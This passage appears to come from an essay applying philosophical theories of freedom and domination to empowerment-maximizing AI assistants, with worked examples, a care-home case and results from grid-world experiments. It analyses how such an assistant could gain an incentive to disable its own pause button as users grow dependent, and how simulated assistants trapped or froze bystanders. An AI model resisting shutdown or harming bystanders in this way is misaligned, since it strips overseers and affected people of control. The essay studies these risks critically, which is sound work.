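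That figure appears to be far too high. The proof uses the number of bits, but the measure is defined using 2 raised to that number. Under that definition, with γ at 0.99 and the other parameters at 1, the limit falls to about one in a thousand. Losing ten bits means being able to attain only about a thousandth as many goals, so even rare pauses count as a large loss by this measure. The conclusion that the robot will usually allow pausing therefore holds only if people could manage nearly as well without the robot.

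Neutrality also causes trouble here, because it makes the pause button worth one bit, the same as a lamp that is either on or off. A republican would value the button far more, because it helps stop everything else the robot provides from being a favour. An assistant that treats its off switch as one option among many will give up the switch whenever something else is worth more bits.

Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases human power as they measure it. If an elderly man's robot keeps him breathing, a visitor shouldn't be able to destroy it on a whim. That is a reason to decide carefully who may use the button, as hospitals do with ventilators, but it doesn't give the robot authority to decide for itself.

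### Growing dependence

A machine can also gain power while giving people more of it. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot that does research and tells people what it finds. If only the robot can understand some of the findings, it may gain more from them than anyone else does. They think it is debatable whether this matters as long as people become more powerful too. A republican would say it does, because the people affected become less able to resist the robot.

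London and Heidari warn that relying on AI systems for more of our dealings with one another makes us vulnerable to domination. This can happen without any single alarming event. Heitzig and Potham cite a 2025 position paper in which Jan Kulveit and colleagues call the danger gradual disempowerment, meaning that people lose influence little by little as machines take over what they used to do. Heitzig and Potham also cite work on how people lose skills they leave to AI.

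An invented case shows how a measure of attainable goals could encourage this. A man can attain 5 bits' worth of goals alone and 6 bits' worth with an assistant. Every year the assistant takes over more of his affairs, which lets him do more, while he forgets how to manage them himself. The last column gives the highest per-step chance of a pause at which the robot would leave its pause button working, calculated from the definition as before.

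| | Power with the assistant | Power alone | Allows pausing if the chance is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 bits | 5 bits | any chance |
| After one year | 7 bits | 4 bits | 14% |
| After two years | 8 bits | 3 bits | 3.3% |
| After three years | 9 bits | 2 bits | 0.8% |

By this measure, the man's power grows every year as long as the assistant keeps running. After three years, he can attain about 512 goals with the assistant and four without it. The assistant would once have let him pause it as often as he liked, but it now has a reason to disable the pause button if there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that he will press it.

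In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest designing the robot to assume that it may break down at any time. Suppose the assistant could instead have kept the man in practice, leaving him with 8 bits with its help and 5 without. If it assumes it will be out of service more than about 0.9% of the time, it prefers this plan to the one that leaves him with 9 bits with its help and 2 without. This simple, sensible precaution might do more for the man's independence than any list of valuable goals. But it doesn't protect him from a machine that works perfectly and won't let him stop it.

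The capability and republican traditions treat the help of volunteers differently when a disabled woman relies on it to go out. *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, which uses disability as its example, argues that the traditions converge once a list of capabilities explicitly includes self-respect and dignity, as Nussbaum's does. This argument applies if relying on favours undermines a person's standing, but it's less clear that a person loses dignity by relying on a machine that never expects thanks.

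### Unlikely or impossible

Many liberals think republicans have identified a real problem but explained it badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carter, Kramer and others argue that negative liberty, properly measured, can already explain why a slave with a kind master is less free. A slave who must bow to get what he wants lacks the option of getting it without bowing. His future options are also less secure, because a master with unchecked power is generally more likely to interfere than a neighbour without it. On this view, the probability of interference makes the slave less free, and if that probability were zero, he would have no grounds for complaint.

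Republicans answer that interference must be impossible, not just unlikely. A husband may be so kind that he would never restrict his wife, but if her society permits husbands to do so, she is subject to his power even if he doesn't want it. Other people may treat her differently because he has this power, for example by not offering her a job.

Requiring that nobody be able to interfere with a person demands too much, because a stranger could always stab someone in the street. Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner therefore require only that nobody can interfere with impunity. But it is unclear how often the police must catch attackers for this to hold, and punishing an attacker does not undo the harm to the victim. Critics also argue that this view makes everybody dominated, because some group could always join forces against any one person. Frank Lovett and Pettit reply that a group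 dominates only if its members are aware of one another's intentions and have an obvious way to act together. Most crowds of strangers do not meet these conditions, but thousands of copies of one AI model might, because they might coordinate far more easily.

Sean Ingham and Lovett proposed another test in 2019. We can ignore the possibility that someone is hostile if learning for certain that they aren't would make no significant practical difference. In a strongly patriarchal society, news that a particular husband is benevolent would change how others treat his wife, so by this test she is dominated. The same news would change nothing in San Francisco. Critics object that we ignore such possibilities only when they're improbable enough, which brings back the liberal view. They also imagine a terminally ill, deeply depressed wife who, as everyone knows, doesn't want to leave the house.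 News of her husband's benevolence would change nothing, yet his power to keep her inside is as unchecked as before.

If we had proof that a powerful assistant would never turn against its users, a great deal would change, including how closely companies and governments watched it and what people trusted it to do. By Ingham and Lovett's test, this means we can't ignore the possibility that it is hostile, so it dominates the people who depend on it.

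The liberal view is probably right that a sufficiently small risk hardly matters, but in Heitzig and Potham's design the robot estimates that risk from its own model. Suppose a woman can reach four rooms and four places outdoors, and the robot could lock the street door. If the robot's model assigns zero probability to its ever doing so, it calculates her power as 3 bits. An outsider who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it will would put her power at log₂(4 + 4 × 0.9²), or about 2.86 bits. A person choosing whether to live with the robot has good reason to prefer the outsider's estimate, even if only probabilities matter.

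Checks are also harder to maintain against a machine much more capable than its overseers. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares such a machine with an independent central bank. The bank's independence is tolerable partly because legislators can change its mandate, and occasionally do. A legal right to override a superintelligent system would not be enough if people could not use it in practice. Republicans usually respond to domination by reforming institutions, but here the domination would come from the gap in ability itself.

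In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) questions whether domination of this kind would be so bad. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that even a friendly superintelligence would leave people in the position of pets. Luck replies that the same argument would give people a reason to hope that God doesn't exist, since God could interfere with them at will. Luck also imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to destroy every alien civilization that might threaten its comfort. A machine that could never act against human interests would let this happen, while one that dominated humanity could prevent it. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while still letting a dominator step in when that is right, much as good parents dominate their children no more than they must.

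The example shows that preventing an atrocity can be worth some loss of freedom, which few republicans would deny, but not that the power to prevent one should be unchecked. Police who answer to citizens can also prevent murders, and on Pettit's view they can do so without dominating anyone. Luck grants that adults differ from children in ways that matter here, and isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

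Heitzig and Potham's appendix contains a precaution that suits both liberals and republicans better. The designer can make the robot assume that, besides breaking down, it has a small chance of becoming corrupted and then trying to reduce human power as far as possible. A robot that plans for this has a reason to leave people able to stop it, however good its intentions are now. Liberals can read the precaution as a minimum probability of interference, and republicans as a refusal to rely on the master's kindness. It works only if the robot can't lower the assumed chance of corruption, so someone else would have to set and control it.

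## Dividing freedom when one person's options constrain another's

A scheduling assistant that keeps reserving an office's few meeting rooms for one manager leaves the manager's coworkers with fewer places to meet. Yang and colleagues, who give this example, point out that the assistant can do this without intending harm or even knowing about the coworkers. The coworkers are bystanders, people an assistant affects while serving someone else. An assistant that maximizes the manager's empowerment gives no weight to what bystanders lose.

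### Whether one person's gain is another's loss

In the opening of his 1994 book *An Essay on Rights*, Hillel Steiner wrote, "We unavoidably restrict one another's freedom," a line quoted in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory*.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steiner counted people as unfree to do something only if other people made it physically impossible. On this view, a robber who says "Your money or your life!" doesn't reduce the victim's freedom until he carries out the threat. Garnett (2022) describes this as measuring freedom by the range of bodily movements that nothing physically prevents.

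*Escape from Leviathan and the Nature of Liberty* (2006) sets out Steiner's argument that one person's freedom conflicts with another's. Every action needs physical things, if only a place to stand. I am free to act only if I possess those things, or would possess them if I tried. If I possess them, other people don't, so my freedom to act means they are unfree to do anything that requires the same things. Steiner concluded that the total amount of liberty in a society can't rise or fall, and that justice can only concern how it is divided.

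The argument applies better to a chair than to a park, because hundreds of people can walk through a park in an afternoon. Two people can't stand on the same patch of grass at once, but few of them care which patch they stand on. The argument also leaves out natural obstacles such as snowdrifts, which a robot can clear without taking anything from anyone.

Even when people divide a fixed stock of things, the total in bits depends on how they divide it. Suppose two people share out ten rooms, and each can use only their own. If each gets five, they have log₂ 5 bits each, or 4.64 in total. If one gets nine and the other gets one, the total is only 3.17 bits. Adding up bits ranks divisions by the product of the two people's numbers of options, so it already favours equal shares to some extent.

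### Cohen's locked room

In the 1980s, Cohen described a kind of unfreedom that appears only when people are considered as a group. Some workers escape their class by setting up a business, through hard work and luck, and nobody stops the others from trying, so perhaps each worker is free to leave. But there is room for only a few such businesses, and each worker can leave only because most of the others stay. Cohen concluded that workers are individually free to leave but collectively unfree.

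Cohen compared their position to that of ten people in a locked room with one key. Anyone can take the key and leave, but the door shuts for good after one person goes through. If the others stay put, each person can either leave or stay, which is 1 bit of empowerment, so the ten individual figures add up to 10 bits. If all ten could leave independently, the group would have 1,024 possible outcomes, which is also 10 bits. In Cohen's room the group has only eleven possible outcomes, or about 3.46 bits, because either nobody leaves or one of the ten does. Ten assistants could each correctly tell their user that the way out was open, but at least nine of the users would still be stuck.

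Heitzig and Potham mention a possible remedy in a footnote. A designer could calculate the power of every group from the goals its members might pursue together. This would detect the problem in Cohen's room, but the number of groups grows quickly, from 1,023 for ten people to more than a billion for thirty.

Collective unfreedom is also often harmless. For example, nobody minds that no restaurant can seat a whole town at once. Cohen thought his workers had a complaint because their position was a bad one to be stuck in, which we can't learn by counting outcomes.

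### Measuring unequal options

Economists have a standard way to compare two distributions of the same total income. One is more equal if it can be reached from the other by moving money from richer people to poorer ones without making them swap places. Ok and Kranich (1995) adapted this idea to option sets in *The Measurement of Opportunity Inequality*. In their version of a transfer, the person with fewer options gains one that only the person with more options had, and the latter keeps it. If one commuter can only walk and another can walk, take the bus or take the train, letting the first also take the bus makes their opportunities more equal.

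They proved that three conditions are equivalent for two people whose options count equally: one distribution can be reached from another by such transfers, it passes a direct comparison of the two people's sets of options, and every inequality-averse measure of social welfare ranks it at least as high.

The ranking leaves many pairs of distributions undecided because it can't compare two distributions if someone has an option in one that nobody has in the other. Ok and Kranich extended it to cover some obvious cases. They also assumed that both people have the same preferences. Taking the quality of options into account creates another problem. Suppose one person can only take the train, which both prefer, and the other can walk or cycle. If quality breaks ties between sets of equal size, giving the first person a bike makes that person better off than the other. The rules therefore forbid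 the transfer, although giving both people all three options would make them equal.

The main limitation for assistants is that these transfers take nothing away from the richer person. That is true of sharing a bus route or a piece of information, but a colleague can have the meeting room at ten o'clock only if the manager doesn't.

People can also be equal while having little freedom, since two people with one option each are as equal as two people with a hundred each. Philippe Van Parijs, who counts any inability as a lack of freedom, proposed a rule in *Real Freedom for All* (1995) that avoids this problem. Under this rule, a society would first give the people with the least real freedom as much as possible, then do the same for those with the next least, and so on. The rule allows inequality if it leaves the least free people freer than they would otherwise be. Van Parijs thought this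 justified paying everyone the highest unconditional income that a society could sustain. But he also required the society to protect people's security and their ownership of themselves, so it couldn't force one person to work to expand another's options.

Schmidt (2013), in *Freedom and Its Distribution*, rejects maximizing total freedom, giving everyone enough of it, and equalizing it, and defends a rule that combines maximizing with fairness. He also argues that a person who is unable to do something is unfree to do it only if someone else could foreseeably have brought about a better distribution in which they had that freedom. On this view, whoever directs an assistant might make bystanders unfree just by having it ignore them.

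### A bystander on a five-by-five grid

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) raised the problem for caregiving in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, because a device that serves one person may be used in a home with relatives and carers. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang and colleagues tested how often the problem arises in 400 randomly generated worlds. Each world is a grid of 25 squares containing walls, boxes, an assistant, and a simulated user and bystander. The user and the bystander each head for a goal square, score a point on reaching it, and then get a new goal. The user tends to need help because the generator puts boxes next to the user's starting square.

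They trained two kinds of assistant. One maximized the user's empowerment, and the other helped the user reach the current goal. They call the second method goal inference, but according to their appendix the assistant could observe the goal, so it represents the best case for goal inference. Neither assistant's training took the bystander into account. After training, they compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander's empowerment was lower with the trained assistant, with standard errors.

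| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| push boxes next to it | 43% ± 5.0 | 49% ± 5.0 |
| push or pull boxes next to it | 56% ± 5.0 | 61% ± 4.9 |
| move any box at any time | 31% ± 4.6 | 58% ± 4.9 |
| move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% ± 4.4 | 96% ± 2.0 |

Each row covers 100 worlds. The two methods did not differ significantly in the first two rows but clearly did in the last two. An assistant that knew exactly what its user wanted was therefore worse for bystanders once it had enough power over the world. More power didn't always make things worse, since the empowerment-maximizing assistant did less harm when it could move any box than when it had to stand next to a box to move it.

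Yang and colleagues looked closely at some of the worst cases and found a different mechanism in each row:

- The assistant that could only push boxes moved them toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. This happened only when it was maximizing empowerment.
- The assistant that could also pull boxes built a narrow passage and stood in it until the user came that way. This behaviour varied a lot between training runs.
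- The assistant that could move any box left a bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there. Goal inference made this worse, since an empowerment-maximizing assistant had some reason to open up the corner for its user.
- The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user.

They suggest that the goal-inference assistant froze the bystander because its movements interfered with the user's progress. The empowerment calculation already modeled the bystander as moving at random, which reduced the incentive to stop it.

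They also prove that a bystander must lose overall if the assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough. If ten such actions each take at least 0.2 bits from the bystander, and the assistant's other actions give back at most 1.5 bits in total, the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits. This is close to simple arithmetic, but it explains why the same world can be safe with one assistant and not with another.

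By the paper's definition, the percentages count any drop, however small. An assistant no better or worse for bystanders than random moves might show a drop in about half the worlds by chance, so most of the figures in the first two rows are hard to interpret. The 96% is far above that level, while the 27% and 31% suggest that the bystander usually did no worse with an empowerment-maximizing assistant than with a random one.

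But a random assistant is an odd standard because, when freezing is among its possible actions, it will sometimes freeze the bystander for no reason, which makes an assistant that seldom does so look good. A more natural comparison for the bystander is having no assistant at all. The simulated people also never adapted to what the assistant did, whereas a real colleague would complain or start booking rooms earlier. The paper defines empowerment by how people actually behave, but its software estimated it from random moves over three steps. The results show that helping one person can reduce another's control, but not how often this would happen in an office or a home.

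### Adding the bystander to the goal

The obvious fix is to have the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in a separate set of 110 layouts, where people had to fetch a key before they could reach their goals. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 106 of them. Maximizing the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%.

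As a result, the user reached significantly fewer goals than before across the 106 layouts, and the bystander reached significantly more. The 2025 paper had described its methods as able to "empower one person without harming another", which is true only if getting less help doesn't harm the user. In one example from Yang and colleagues, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

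They give the two people equal weight and acknowledge that no fact settles what the weights should be. A person who pays for an assistant may reasonably expect it to favor them somewhat, as a lawyer would. The method also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which may be realistic for a family at home but not for strangers in a street.

### A score that limits trade-offs

Heitzig and Potham wanted a robot that serves everybody and doesn't concentrate power in a few hands. They derived a score for a whole population from assumptions about how it should behave:

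- It depends only on how much power each person has, not on who they are.
- It rises whenever one person gains power and nobody loses any.
- People whose power is the same under two plans don't affect which plan ranks higher.
- Adding a person with unlimited power leaves it unchanged.
- Reducing everybody's chances of attaining their goals in the same proportion doesn't change the ranking of plans.
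- Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises it, provided they don't change places.
- For one person alone, power in two unrelated areas of life adds up.

They show that the sixth assumption can be replaced by another, that some losses to one person can't be made up by any gain to someone equally powerful. Either way, the result is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I)

Here I is one person's power in bits, the sum runs over everyone, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets how strongly the score penalizes inequality. A larger sum means a lower score. When ξ is 2, a person who can be sure of attaining any one of k goals adds 1/k² to the sum, so someone with two options adds 1/4 and someone with only one possible outcome adds 1.

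Suppose four people have 1 bit each. Each adds a quarter to the sum, so the sum is 1 and the score is 0. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person alone adds 1. The other three still add something, however powerful they become, so the sum stays above 1 and the score stays below 0. No gain to the three can make up for the one person's loss.

With four others instead of three, the protection disappears. Five people with 1 bit each have a sum of 1.25. If one falls to 0 bits and the other four rise above 2 bits each, the sum drops below 1.25 and the score improves. In general, gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others who also start with 1 bit cannot outweigh the loss of a person's only bit. Protecting that bit against gains to a million others would require a ξ of about 20, and the score would then depend almost entirely on the worst-off person.

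In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1, which protects a person's last bit against gains to one other person. They worked out that when people have many options, taking one from someone can be justified by giving two more to somebody with the same number, or five more to somebody with twice as many.

They acknowledge that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights, which Pattanaik and the economist Kotaro Suzumura had analysed. But their formula differs from a minimal right because it gives no special treatment to a person's last choice. If four people each have 20 bits, or about a million options, and ξ is 2, then halving one person's options can't be made up for by any gain to the other three either. A person's last choice can even be traded away if the others start with less, since taking someone's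 only bit is an improvement if it raises another person from 0 bits to more than 1.

A stranger consequence is that the score rises when there are fewer people, because each person adds to the sum and a larger sum lowers the score. If one of the four people with 1 bit died and the software stopped counting them, the score would rise from 0 to about 0.42. Heitzig and Potham note that questions about population and about who counts as human will arise in large settings. A designer would at least have to make the software keep counting people who die.

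### Four residents and a lounge

A single case makes the differences between these rules easier to see. Four residents of a small care home can each reach only their own room and a shared lounge. A robot can carry out one of three plans or leave the home as it is. It could turn the lounge into a garage for a minibus, which would take three of the residents to 63 places. The fourth is too frail to travel and would be confined to her room. It could instead add a garden and a workshop that all four can use. Or it could keep the lounge, build a small terrace for the fourth resident, and buy a car that gives the other three access to 14 places.

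| Plan | Places the fourth resident can reach | Places each of the others can reach | Total bits | Fewest bits | Heitzig and Potham's score (ξ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| minibus and garage | 1 | 64 | 18 | 0 | −0.001 |
| garden and workshop | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| car and terrace | 3 | 16 | 13.58 | 1.58 | 3.03 |

A robot that adds up bits chooses the minibus and shuts the fourth resident in. Van Parijs's priority for the least free favours the garden and workshop. Heitzig and Potham's score favours the car and terrace, because the large gain to three people outweighs the fourth resident having one place fewer than under the garden plan. If ξ were above about 4.8, their score would also favour the garden and workshop. Equality alone gives no reason to prefer the garden plan to doing nothing, since both are perfectly equal.

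A threshold might instead require that everyone be able to reach at least two places. Only the minibus plan fails that test, so the robot needs another rule to choose among the rest. Under Nussbaum's thresholds, it would also matter what the places are for. The lounge might be the only place where the fourth resident sees other people, in which case a private terrace wouldn't replace it.

A right not to be confined would also rule out the minibus. To see how a right differs from a threshold, suppose instead that steps keep the other three residents in their rooms, while the fourth gets out by a ramp. The robot could move the ramp to a landing that the other three share. Three people would then be above the threshold instead of one, the total would rise from 1 bit to 3, and Heitzig and Potham's score would improve from −1.70 to −0.81. Van Parijs's priority rule, without the protections he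 placed around it, would also favour the move. The robot would be forbidden to move the ramp only if the fourth resident had a right to keep it.

Whether she has that right depends on facts that a count of options leaves out, such as whether she owns the ramp or the home promised it to her. The libertarian Robert Nozick treated freedom mainly as a limit on what may be done to people. Schmidt objects to this because the three residents behind the steps lack freedom too. The objection seems right if the home owns the ramp. It is much less convincing if the robot would have to lock the fourth resident in to free the others, because it would then be using her confinement as a means to their freedom.

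Rights have a practical advantage for a private assistant, which can avoid locking people in or freezing them without estimating the power of everyone in the street. In Yang and colleagues' worlds, goal inference reduced the bystander's empowerment 96% of the time when the assistant could freeze people and 58% of the time when it couldn't, although the two figures come from different layouts. A ban on freezing would probably have prevented much of the harm, but it would not have freed the bystander in the corner, whom the assistant harmed only by leaving a box where it was.

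In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot serves its own user but may not take actions that lower the population's power in the long run. But this limit applies to the combined score, so it could still allow the ramp to be moved.

### Whether equal bits are equal freedom

All these comparisons assume that one person's bit is worth as much as another's. Whether that holds in the care home depends on what the designer records, as it did with the commuter's cars. If the software distinguishes whether residents are in bed, in a chair or at the window of their own rooms, each has four options, counting the lounge. Under the minibus plan the fourth resident keeps three of them, so she loses only about 0.42 bits. With ξ at 2, doing nothing scores 2 and the minibus plan scores about 3.16. The protection for her last bit no longer stops the robot from closing the lounge,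 because she can still choose between the bed, the chair and the window in her own room. Few people are down to a single bit when their lives are described in enough detail.

Counting bits also ignores people's preferences. Suppose a keen swimmer can get to four chess clubs and a keen chess player can get to four pools. Each has 2 bits, so a robot that equalizes or adds up bits has no reason to do anything. Yet both would be better off if they swapped places, as an assistant would quickly learn by asking them.

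Counting only the options that each person wants would fix this case, but it would also direct less help to people who had learned to want little. Van Parijs tried to avoid both problems when he considered what a society owes to disabled people. He held that a person is owed compensation for having worse abilities and circumstances than another only if everybody, whatever their idea of a good life, would prefer to have the other person's. Neither the swimmer nor the chess player would be owed compensation under this test, since each has something that somebody would prefer. Almost certainly nobody would prefer the situation of a resident confined to one room, so she could be owed compensation even if she had stopped complaining.

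The test needs no common scale of value, but one person's unusual preference can change its result. If a single hermit would sincerely choose the room over the 64 places, then not everybody would prefer the places, and the fourth resident is owed nothing. Van Parijs therefore counted only preferences that people hold with a real understanding of what they involve and that are available to others in their society, so someone has to decide whether the hermit's preference qualifies.
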